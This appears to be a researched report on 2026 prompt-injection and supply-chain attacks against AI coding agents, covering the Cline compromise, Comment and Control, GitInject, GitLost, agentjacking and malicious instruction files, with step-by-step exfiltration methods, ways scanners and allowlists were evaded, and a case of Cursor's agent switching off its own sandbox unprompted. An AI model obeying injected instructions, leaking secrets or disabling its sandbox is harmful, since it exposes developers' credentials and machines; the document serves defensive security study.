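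The thief must have obtained the token before using it on 17 February. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, but by then Cline had removed the workflow. If the token came from this route, the theft almost certainly began before disclosure. (Snyk has a security partnership with Cline.)

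Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found evidence of an earlier attack by recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated "github-actions" had filed the issue on 28 January, closed it about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". The original title closely followed the attack text in Khan's test repository. Khan had kept his report private, but the repository was public at the time, so anyone watching his GitHub activity could have seen his experiments.

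A few days later, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed at a step that Khan's cache-poisoning tool modifies. Khan took this as a sign that someone had poisoned the cache, possibly with that tool. He thought the triage workflow was the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm that it had been used.

Bargury says he is highly confident that the owner of the same account stole the token and published version 2.3.0, probably as a demonstration. The evidence for the attempted injection is good, but the evidence linking it to the release three weeks later is weaker, because it rests mainly on timing and the harmless choice of package. Someone else could have used the same public test repository or received the token from the first attacker. Bargury used an AI tool to investigate, and his report is inconsistent about whether he recovered one of the attacker's deleted scripts.

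### How trusted publishing replaces a stored token

Trusted publishing removes the need to store a publish token that someone could copy. The registry instead checks which workflow is asking to publish:

1. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity, using a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC).
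3. npm verifies the statement and compares it with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm accepts a short-lived credential for that release.

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation describes the same exchange for package registries in general. npm also attaches a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source code and workflow run behind a release. GitHub (2025) made the npm service generally available on 31 July 2025, almost five months before Cline added its triage agent.

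Cline seems to have already enabled trusted publishing at the time of the attack. Plate found a nightly version that npm had accepted through trusted publishing. The number in its name looks like a timestamp for 12:17 UTC on 17 February, 51 minutes after the malicious release and seven hours before Cline responded. Likhith says that all earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing, but that may be too broad, since Khan had listed a stored npm token among the secrets in the nightly process.

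Either way, the old token still worked, because npm accepts ordinary tokens alongside trusted publishing unless a maintainer disallows them in a separate setting. Optimism, a blockchain developer that has described its own move to trusted publishing, notes that the automated workflow keeps working when tokens are disallowed. If Cline had used that setting, npm would have rejected the upload on 17 February even though the exposed token was still active.

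Until September 2026, an npm package could have only one trusted publishing configuration, so some maintainers kept long-lived tokens for release paths it didn't cover, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Cline may have kept a token for this reason, since it published preview and normal versions under one package name, though this isn't in its post-mortem.

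Trusted publishing would not have stopped the cache attack. An attacker inside the approved workflow doesn't need to steal the short-lived credentials, which GitHub's 2025 announcement says "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". Altered files from the cache could change the software before the workflow publishes it, and the published version would still carry a genuine attestation. Optimism lists compromised dependencies at build time among the risks that remain. However, the attacker would have had to act during a nightly run and couldn't have kept a token for later use. The npm setting would not have protected the marketplace tokens.

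StepSecurity's monitoring flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes, partly because the release had no attestation and came from a user account. Users could apply the same check before installing an update, but Plate points out that a project may indirectly depend on hundreds or thousands of packages, so the check needs support from the package manager.

### How far this was an AI failure

Most of the links in the attack chain would have been weaknesses even in a project with no AI agent. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes how he used the same cache tool to get from an ordinary script injection to a token belonging to the Angular project's automated account. Attackers had also hijacked releases through badly configured workflows before. Snyk compares Cline with Ultralytics, an AI software project whose build process attackers compromised in December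 2024 to publish malicious Python packages. The unanswered report and the failed revocation were common human mistakes.

The attacker got in through the agent. An issue title is normally harmless unless a maintainer makes a specific programming mistake, such as pasting it into a shell script. Cline's maintainers put the title into a prompt, which is a normal way to use a language model, and gave the model a shell. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The description is fair if injected text can make the model run a command, as it did with Claude in Khan's tests.

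A more resistant model would have made the attack harder, but an attacker can file another issue when the first fails. Bargury found that the suspicious account opened and closed several more over the next few days. Removing the agent's ability to run commands and write files would have been more reliable, because an attacker could reach the cache only by running code on the machine. Without the shared cache, the same injection would have exposed the Anthropic key but not the publish tokens.

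Cline removed the triage agent and stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. In June 2026, GitHub introduced read-only caches, which closed the cache route for other projects too. GitHub's announcement cites script injection and pwn requests as the reasons and doesn't mention AI agents. GitHub has also added a cache-mode setting that lets maintainers limit an individual job's access to the cache.

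## The AI vendors' own GitHub workflows (April to September 2026)

Cline's maintainers exposed their triage agent by changing a default setting. In 2026 several researchers examined the default settings and example workflows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub supply. A project can add an agent by copying one of these examples. The copied workflow calls the vendor's action, a packaged step that GitHub downloads whenever the workflow runs. A mistake in the example or the action can therefore reach many projects. Isbarov and colleagues found roughly 30,300 workflow files for Claude Code Action.

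### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he named Comment and Control. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The name plays on "command and control", the servers through which attackers normally direct compromised machines. According to Guan's own account, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) reproduces, he needed no such server because he sent the instructions and collected the stolen secrets through GitHub.

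He attacked three agents:

| Agent | Where the attacker writes | Secrets exposed | How they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Anthropic API key, GITHUB_TOKEN | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title, body and comments | Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | An HTML comment hidden in an issue | GITHUB_TOKEN, a Copilot token, a personal access token and one other credential | A file in a pull request |

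Claude Code Security Review is an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for security problems. It pasted the pull request's title into the prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools and gave the agent every environment variable in the job. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to run commands. Claude ran them and reported the output, including the keys, as a security finding.

This attack works only where a workflow gives secrets to pull requests from outsiders, for example by using `pull_request_target`. Guan acknowledges this limit but doesn't estimate how many projects meet the condition. The limit doesn't apply to the Gemini attack, which starts from an issue.

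Copilot's agent had the most protection. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell, scanned its commits for secrets and let it connect only to approved sites. Guan got past each measure:

- The shell no longer held the secrets, but the programs running alongside it did, and the shell could read their environment variables.
- The scanner looked for the characteristic first letters of GitHub tokens, so it missed them once the agent had encoded the text.
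- The approved sites included GitHub itself, so the agent could send the encoded secrets out in a pull request.

A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot, but saw only a harmless debugging request. Trail of Bits had reported in August 2025 that GitHub removed HTML comments before passing an issue to this agent. The two accounts conflict, and it isn't clear whether GitHub's filter had changed or missed this case.

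Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across several vendors. Daelman had already examined actions from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2025, so the Copilot attack is the more original part of Guan's work.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar flaw in a proprietary assistant that IBM Research tested in 2025. The assistant fixes GitHub issues when a developer tags them. The researchers hid instructions in a link with no visible text, and the assistant followed them. Its developers had considered the tag a sufficient safeguard because a user who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But users can't meaningfully consent to instructions that the page doesn't display.

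### A permission check that any GitHub App could pass

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a way around Claude Code Action's default rule that only people with write access can start it. RyotaK works for GMO Flatt Security, which sells security testing, and reported the flaw to Anthropic in January 2026.

The action approved every GitHub App, which is an account for a program, without checking its permissions. Anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. Exempting apps from the permission check looked reasonable because administrators normally choose which apps to install. One of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a person, but the mode that projects use for automatic jobs such as triage did not.

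The full attack had five steps:

1. The attacker creates an app and uses it to open an issue in the target repository.
2. The action accepts the app, and Claude reads the issue. The text imitates an error message and suggests commands that would fix the supposed error.
3. Claude reads the environment variables of its own process and copies them into the issue, which the workflow permits it to edit.
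4. With two of those variables, the attacker obtains a signed statement from GitHub that identifies him as the workflow. This is the same OIDC mechanism that npm uses for trusted publishing.
5. Anthropic's server accepts the statement and returns a token that can change the repository's code and workflows.

Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository. An attacker could have altered the action there, and every project that used it would then have run the altered version. RyotaK shows a test commit he made through the flaw, but he presents the wider compromise only as a possibility.

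Anthropic fixed the check in four days. RyotaK then reported a second problem that attackers could exploit without an app. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues set the `allowed_non_write_users` option to accept everyone, as Cline's maintainers had done. Anthropic had documented this option as a significant risk but listed issue labelling as a suitable use, provided the workflow's token could change only issues.

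RyotaK showed how even that token could lead to control of the code. The action published a summary of each run by default, and an injected instruction could make Claude include the token in that summary. The attacker could then wait for a maintainer to file an issue mentioning Claude, which would start a second workflow, the one that Anthropic's setup creates by default. Using the token, the attacker could edit the issue before the agent fetched it. The second workflow can obtain a token with write access to the code, and it would treat the attacker's text as the maintainer's request. The flaw is similar to the one with tool descriptions that change after approval, because the action checked who had created the issue and then used text that someone else had changed.

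Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts, and made the action ignore issues edited after the workflow began. RyotaK still advises against the option. He says he has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

In June, Microsoft (2026) reported another route to the same secrets. An attacker who could influence Claude Code might get it to open sensitive files on the runner with its Read tool. VPN Central's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets* reports that the exposed data included the Anthropic API key and that Anthropic had fixed the problem on 5 May.

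### Three harnesses with different mistakes

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, which they had studied in the vendors' own repositories. They warned that other organisations could inherit the same exposure because the vendors shipped similar default configurations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. The presenter has a professional interest in the subject because he builds AI agents that test software for security flaws.

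The work on Claude Code went through three rounds. At first, the harness checked shell commands for characters that can introduce a second command. The researchers avoided those characters by using an ordinary option of an approved Git command to start another program. After Anthropic removed most shell commands, the researchers found that the harness automatically approved more than 40 file-reading commands but confined only some of them to the project's folder.

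Anthropic then closed the channel the researchers had used to get secrets out. For the third round, they used Hugging Face, one of about 98 websites that the agent could visit without approval. Anyone can publish AI models there, and the site displays how often each one is downloaded. The researchers created 64 repositories on the site, one for each character that could occur in the secret. The agent visited the repository for each character of the secret in order, and the researchers reconstructed the secret from the changes in the public download counts.

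Google's harness withheld secrets from the agent's shell but left them in the parent process, where the agent could still read them. Guan had found the same mistake in Copilot. Google's harness also did not enforce its list of permitted commands while the agent was running.

OpenAI had tried to separate untrusted text from credentials. In its workflow for finding duplicate issues, one agent read the untrusted text, and a second agent held the GitHub token and applied the label. A conventional program checked the first agent's answer before the second agent started. But both agents worked in the same folder, so an injection could make the first agent write an AGENTS.md file there, which the second agent would then load as instructions.

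The approved Git command also has a parallel in the IBM test. The assistant's developers had allowed a short list of shell commands and banned some dangerous options, but they did not block other features of two permitted commands that could run arbitrary programs. Eykholt and colleagues used these features to take control of the container that ran the assistant, which could also reach copies of other customers' repositories.

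### Instruction files in unmerged pull requests

An attacker can also supply an instruction file by including it in a pull request. Isbarov and colleagues focus mainly on this method in GitInject, their framework for testing attacks on real workflows. Three of the four researchers are at Virginia Tech, and the fourth is at the company AI Sequrity.

GitInject creates a temporary repository on GitHub, installs a vendor's workflow, and files a malicious issue or pull request. After the workflow runs, GitInject inspects the repository for evidence such as a token in a comment, then deletes everything. Many earlier tests of prompt injection gave the model imitation tools and recorded what it tried to do. The researchers tested eleven attacks against workflows for agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline), with five runs for each combination of attack, workflow and model.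 Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow they tried, 15 succeeded.

The attack through an instruction file works as follows:

1. An outsider opens a pull request that adds a file called CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md.
2. The workflow's checkout step copies the project onto the runner with the proposed changes included.
3. The harness finds the file and loads it as guidance from the project's owner, before the agent looks at the pull request.
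4. The agent reviews the pull request while following its author's instructions.

No maintainer has accepted the file yet, and the agent may be running to help decide whether to accept it. Claude Code Action instructed the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. Developers face a related risk on their own computers when they open a project that contains such a file.

In one test, the attack changed the agent's judgement without stealing anything. The pull request added a module that took slightly longer to compare secret tokens when more characters matched, so an attacker could guess a token piece by piece by measuring response times. The accompanying CLAUDE.md said that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and that the agent should not comment on them. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but with the file present, its review described the token comparison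 as properly handled.

To separate the effect of the file from that of the request, the researchers also put the same instructions in the text of a pull request. This table gives the number of attacks that succeeded against each model:

| Model | Through the text of an issue or pull request | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
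| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven of the nine models followed the instruction files, while six resisted every attack in the first column. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in SKILL-INJECT, but it followed both files here. The newest Claude and GPT models resisted, but the newest Gemini model didn't. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

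The attacks' wording seems to have mattered little. The researchers had another model rewrite two of them in ten ways each and tried the results on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked in CLAUDE.md and failed in the pull request's text. Wording had a large effect in MCPTox, but those tests all placed the text in a tool description. Models have presumably learned to distrust commands in a pull request, but that training doesn't help when the harness labels the same commands as the owner's.

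Each combination succeeded in either all five runs or none. Five runs are too few to estimate success rates precisely, and an attack that failed all five could still work up to 43 percent of the time.

The results also depend on how a project sets up its workflow. The researchers changed Google's workflow to use `pull_request_target`, because GitHub would otherwise have withheld the Gemini key from an outsider's pull request. The Claude and Codex review workflows ran on the more restricted `pull_request`, so those attacks would matter most in projects that choose to run their reviews with secrets.

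Two of the attacks also succeeded on GitLab and Hugging Face when the researchers put them in CLAUDE.md. On Hugging Face, Claude also leaked a token in all five runs when the request was in the pull request's text. The same approach had failed on the other two platforms.

### The credential left on disk, and what removing it achieves

In OpenAI's workflow with GPT-4o mini, an instruction in a pull request was enough to make the agent read the GITHUB_TOKEN that the checkout step leaves on disk and post it in a comment. Google's workflow already set `persist-credentials: false`, which stops the checkout step from saving the token.

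This setting doesn't protect keys stored elsewhere. The Gemini harness kept its API key out of the agent's shell, but the key remained in the parent process, as in the August disclosure. All three Gemini models retrieved the key when the instruction to do so was in GEMINI.md, but refused when it was in a pull request's text.

The researchers then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also ran five harmless review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented:

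| Defence | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the token during checkout | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's commands | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown (.md) files from the checkout | 4 | 3 |
| All three of the above | 4 | 2 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 0 |

Changing the checkout setting had no drawbacks, so the researchers recommend it for every project, whether or not it uses an agent. Restricting commands can't prevent a manipulated review, because the agent can leave something out without running a command. Removing Markdown files helped prevent manipulated reviews, but it also deletes legitimate documentation, and harnesses increasingly load instructions from other kinds of file. Gemini CLI, for example, reads custom commands from TOML files, which the researchers didn't test.

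The filter for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders. It also ends automatic review of outside contributions, which may be why a project wanted the agent. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback, and once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before.

One of the two attacks that survived the first three defences only wasted money. A very long pull request that asked for a very long answer cost the project's owner $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, and still cost $0.32 when the model refused.

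### Why simulated tests missed most of the successful attacks

Isbarov and colleagues also ran a set of attacks through three older benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. They compared the results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 had succeeded on GitHub and 55 had failed:

| Benchmark | Real successes it missed (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Overall agreement with GitHub |
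|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 (71.4%) | 8 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu had the highest agreement only because most attacks failed in reality. A benchmark that always predicted failure would also have been right 79.7 percent of the time.

Most of the missed attacks relied on something that exists only on a real runner, such as the saved token. When a model followed an instruction to read that token, the simulated shell returned nothing, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack. The false alarms occurred because a simulated agent could send data to an outside server, which a real workflow's network restrictions would have blocked.

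GitHub's rules about events can also stop an attack that looks convincing. In one case, instructions in a test's error message led Claude to point an official release at unreviewed code. The attack succeeded in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's fork, so the researchers left the attack out of their results.

The 71.4 percent figure depends on which tasks the researchers chose, so it isn't a general error rate for AgentDojo. They chose six of the ten underlying tasks because those depended on the state of a real runner, which AgentDojo wasn't designed to imitate. Still, the comparison shows that a good score on a simulated benchmark is poor evidence that a particular workflow is safe. Such benchmarks, including MCPTox, mainly measure whether a model obeys injected instructions, but an attack's success also depends on whether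 the workflow gives the agent the authority to carry them out and lets the result reach the attacker.

### GitLost: one public issue and an organisation's private code

In another GitInject test, an issue asked Cline's agent to list the owner's private repositories, and the agent posted the names publicly. Levi went further in *GitLost* (July 2026) and obtained the contents of a private file. He works for Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

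He targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets a team describe an automated job in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out. The workflow he attacked started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and had permission to read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

Levi filed an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched README files from both the public repository and a private one, then posted their contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi found after repeated attempts that adding the word "Additionally" made the model comply instead of refusing.

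The attack closely resembles Invariant's demonstration with the Pac-Man game, but no user had to ask about the issues because the organisation had automated the whole process. GitHub designed these workflows to keep write access away from the agent, but the attack only needed the workflow to post a comment, which it was meant to do.

The broad read access was essential because the workflow's ordinary GITHUB_TOKEN cannot read private code in other repositories. Someone must deliberately give the agent more. An agent that answers questions across several projects may need that extra access, but it should not post its answers where strangers can read them.

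Levi published the issue and a record of the workflow run, which involved repositories that Noma controlled. He calls the finding a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, but doesn't show how many organisations use a similar configuration. He also says that an attacker needs no credentials, although filing an issue does require a GitHub account, which is free.

### Fixes, bounties and missing advisories

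The vendors fixed many of these flaws and paid some of the researchers, but they published few warnings. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the vendors issued a public advisory or assigned a CVE for the Comment and Control flaws. A CVE is the standard identifier that security tools use to recognise a vulnerability.

| Report | Vendor's response | Payment |
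|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, to Anthropic | Rated it 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command and updated the documentation | $100 |
| Comment and Control, to Google | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
| Comment and Control, to GitHub | Closed the report, then reopened it and called the cause an architectural limitation | $500 |
| RyotaK's findings, to Anthropic | Rated them 7.8 out of 10 and made several rounds of fixes | $4,800 |

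Anthropic told Guan that its review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is a reasonable description of an action meant for trusted contributors. But if Anthropic considers the flaw critical, users need to know that the action is unsafe with anyone else's pull requests, and those who have already installed it may never reread the documentation. Guan also points out that the command Anthropic blocked was only one of several ways to read the same secrets. He recommends allowing only the few commands an agent needs instead of blocking dangerous ones.

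GitHub first told Guan that the Copilot problem was a known issue and that it couldn't reproduce his result. Guan replied with the Copilot code that removes secrets from the agent's shell, as evidence that GitHub had intended to prevent the problem. GitHub reopened the report and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to restrict. That description of the cause may be accurate, but it doesn't address Guan's objection that a protection GitHub had built did not work.

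RyotaK describes Anthropic as very responsive but thinks the rewards for this kind of research are too low for the damage such flaws could cause. In the August case, Anthropic initially said that reading files outside the project was not part of its threat model. It later issued several patches and, according to eSecurity Planet, assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust, and OpenAI gave its two agents separate copies of the project.

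The lack of advisories matters most to users who pin an action to a fixed version. Security guides often recommend pinning so that a compromised update can't reach the project automatically, but a pinned project also misses the vendor's fixes unless someone knows to update. Guan's main complaint is that nobody tells these users they are exposed.

A published fix may not reach projects that copied a vendor's example. When Anthropic improves its action, projects that follow the latest version receive the change, but their own workflow files don't change. A project that copied the triage example with `allowed_non_write_users` open to everyone will keep that setting until a maintainer edits it.

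## The developer's machine: trusted folders and approval prompts (June to November 2026)

Unlike an agent running unattended on GitHub, an agent on a developer's own computer can be made to wait for the user's approval. The harness usually prompts the user to confirm that they trust the folder the agent will work in, and to approve particular commands. From June 2026, researchers published several attacks that can succeed once the user has agreed. Vendors declined some of the resulting reports, saying that the user had given approval.

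### What the user agrees to, and for how long

Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a folder when a project includes its own configuration files. The user's decision applies to the whole folder, so in Codex it also covers an instruction file added months later.

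A user can approve a command just once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". According to *Permission Modes*, a third-party guide from Claude Code Playbook, Claude Code remembers the second choice for the project folder, while permission to edit files ends with the session.

How often the user sees a prompt depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes these:

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking | Intended use |
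|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default`) | Reads files | Sensitive work |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads and edits files | Code the user is reviewing anyway |
| `plan` | Reads files | Exploring a project before changing it |
| `auto` | Any action that a second model, the classifier, lets through | Long tasks, fewer prompts |
| `dontAsk` | Only what the user approved in advance; it refuses the rest | Restricted automation |
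| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything, with no review | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

The harness enforces the permission mode, so neither a user's chat message nor an injected sentence can change it by telling Claude to stop asking for approval. The enforcement has had bugs, though. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a vendor's guide that lists Claude Code's changes, includes a 6 November fix for a bug that could hide part of a command from the permission checks.

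Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional preview. According to Morph, terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since 28 September unless someone has configured another mode. Codex has a similar feature called auto-review.

A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs, whereas the permission mode determines who approves the command. The sandbox helps only if the agent can't turn it off. In a test by the company Forever Security, Cursor's sandbox blocked a malicious command, but the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the attacker's text hadn't told it to. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that the user had approved the command with a single keypress. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

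### A setup step that gave an attacker control

Developers often ask an agent to get an unfamiliar project running. In June Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, turned this request into an attack on Claude Code. They work for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, which also markets a scanner. Their test project looked like a tool for deploying software, and the attack went as follows:

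1. Claude Code installed the project's required packages and tried to use the program.
2. The program stopped with an error message, which explained that the user had to initialise it first and gave the command.
3. Claude ran that command, which started a setup script.
4. The script looked up a DNS TXT record, a piece of text that the owner of an internet domain can publish, and ran the text as a command.
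5. That command opened a connection to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could control the computer with the developer's permissions.

The developer saw two lines, an initialisation message and a message that the environment was ready. The attacker could now read every key in the environment variables and add an SSH key to get back in later.

The script in the repository ran whatever text a stranger's domain supplied, and a reviewer who opened the script could have seen that. Hall and Engelbrecht overstate the case when they write that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner or reviewer would catch the attack. They are right that the final command was stored elsewhere, where the attacker could replace it at any time, as AIR did with the page its skill linked to. The approval prompt is a weaker safeguard than review here, because it would have shown only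 the harmless-looking initialisation command. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore want agents to display what a setup command will run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch.

They report one demonstration and no success rate. A study of README files gives some idea of how often agents accept such steps. Researchers added instructions that looked like normal setup, such as uploading configuration data to a team server, and agents sent private data out in up to 85 percent of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*. *A README File Told My AI Agent to Leak My Secrets*, a developer's post about the study, adds that none of 15 human reviewers noticed the instructions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that reading the documentation before approving a command may not help much.

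Auto mode replaces the human reviewer with a model, and in July the AI Now Institute showed that this reviewer can fail too. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, a widely used Python library. A note in the README recommended a security-checking script, which started a hidden program disguised as the compiled form of a harmless source file next to it. When a user asked the agent to test the project's security, it ran the script without an approval prompt (The Hacker News, *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked*, 2026).

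Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Newer models sometimes detected that the program didn't match its supposed source, but still ran it. The researchers conclude that a model update can't fix the problem, though success on four models doesn't establish what later models will do. The attack also required auto mode or auto-review, which The Hacker News described in July as options that users had to turn on. Since September, that condition has been much easier to meet in Claude Code.

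### A false error report from a trusted service

A developer can also trust a service without trusting everyone who writes to it. Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps, and its MCP server lets a coding agent read them. To send a report, a website needs only an identifier that Sentry designed to be public, so anyone can copy it from the site's code and submit their own report.

In June, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, used this to attack developers' agents and called the method "agentjacking". The false report included a section formatted like Sentry's own advice on resolving an error, with a command to run an npm package. When a developer asked the agent to fix the open errors, it fetched the report and ran the command with the developer's permissions. A malicious GitHub issue would have the same result, but developers may be less wary of an error log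 because they expect software to write it.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) found 2,388 organisations with identifiers that an attacker could use, and more than 100 agents that acted on Tenet's reports. Muncaster's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (2026) adds an 85 percent success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and reports that agents ran the command even when their prompts warned them to ignore untrusted data.

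The 85 percent figure doesn't apply to the 2,388 exposed organisations. An organisation counts as exposed if its identifier is public, but the attack also needs a developer there who has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it to fix errors. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, including one at a Fortune 100 technology firm. This is more striking, because many earlier researchers attacked only their own accounts. All of these findings come from Tenet.

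Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter. A filter can stop reports that resemble Tenet's, but an attacker can reword them. Sentry also can't close its reporting channel, because it needs that channel to collect errors.

### A folder the user trusted before the file arrived

In October, Forever Security reported finding a malicious instruction file on a customer's computer. The company's software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package, and its researchers traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The 13 KB file targeted Codex and read like ordinary engineering guidelines. This seems to have mattered, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

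The Downloads folder matters because a website can save a file there without a click or permission from the user. Operating systems require confirmation before running a downloaded program, but they have no such check for text files. Codex treats the folder as trusted once the user has worked in it. If someone opens Codex there and asks for anything, it reads the file before starting the task.

Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever Security reproduced the attack and then wrote a different one for Claude Code:

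| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the file | The unknown attacker | The researchers |
| What the file requests | A new entry in the agent's settings and a malicious package | A settings change that sends the agent's model requests to another server |
| How often the agent complied | More than 90 percent of tests | About 50 percent |
| What the attacker gains | A command that runs in every later Codex session, in any folder | The user's login token, and later the ability to run commands |

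The two products' rates can't be compared fairly because the attacks differ, but Weizman and Samet found Claude Code much harder to fool. In most of the Codex tests, the researchers used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

The Claude attack presented the new server as a company's internal gateway. Every request to the model carries the user's login token, so the server's owner could copy the token and take over the account. When Claude Code next started in that folder, the server could also pose as the model and send back commands. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers got commands to run within the same session. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* applies the 50 percent figure to the whole attack chain, while Help Net Security applies it to the settings change.

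According to Forever's data, about half of its customers have run agents in this folder, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code there. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent might download the file itself. But nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* notes that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a compromised site. BleepingComputer used harmless text to confirm that a page can save a file this way. The case is good evidence that someone tried to attack Codex users, but weaker evidence that the attack came through the web.

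### Approved commands that store secrets

A remembered approval can expose a secret even if no attacker has given the agent instructions. When a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code can save the exact command in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder. If the command includes a database password, the file stores the password in plain text.

Claude Code's "Don't ask again" file should stay on the developer's computer. Claude Code adds it to the user's personal list of files that Git ignores, but not to the project's own list. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that this protection isn't copied with the project. Someone who copies the project to another computer can therefore upload the file with the rest of the code.

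In early November the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file on GitHub. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1 percent) held at least one real secret, for a total of 1,379 different secrets. Apiiro's larger total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also counts those in older versions of the file, in a settings file that teams share deliberately, and in saved conversations with agents, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key worked.

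GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counted 31,088 credentials in everything uploaded from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, including files that people had since removed. Of these, 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. The security company Lakera had found the same kind of leak in npm packages in April. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 30 of the 428 packages containing the settings file exposed working credentials.

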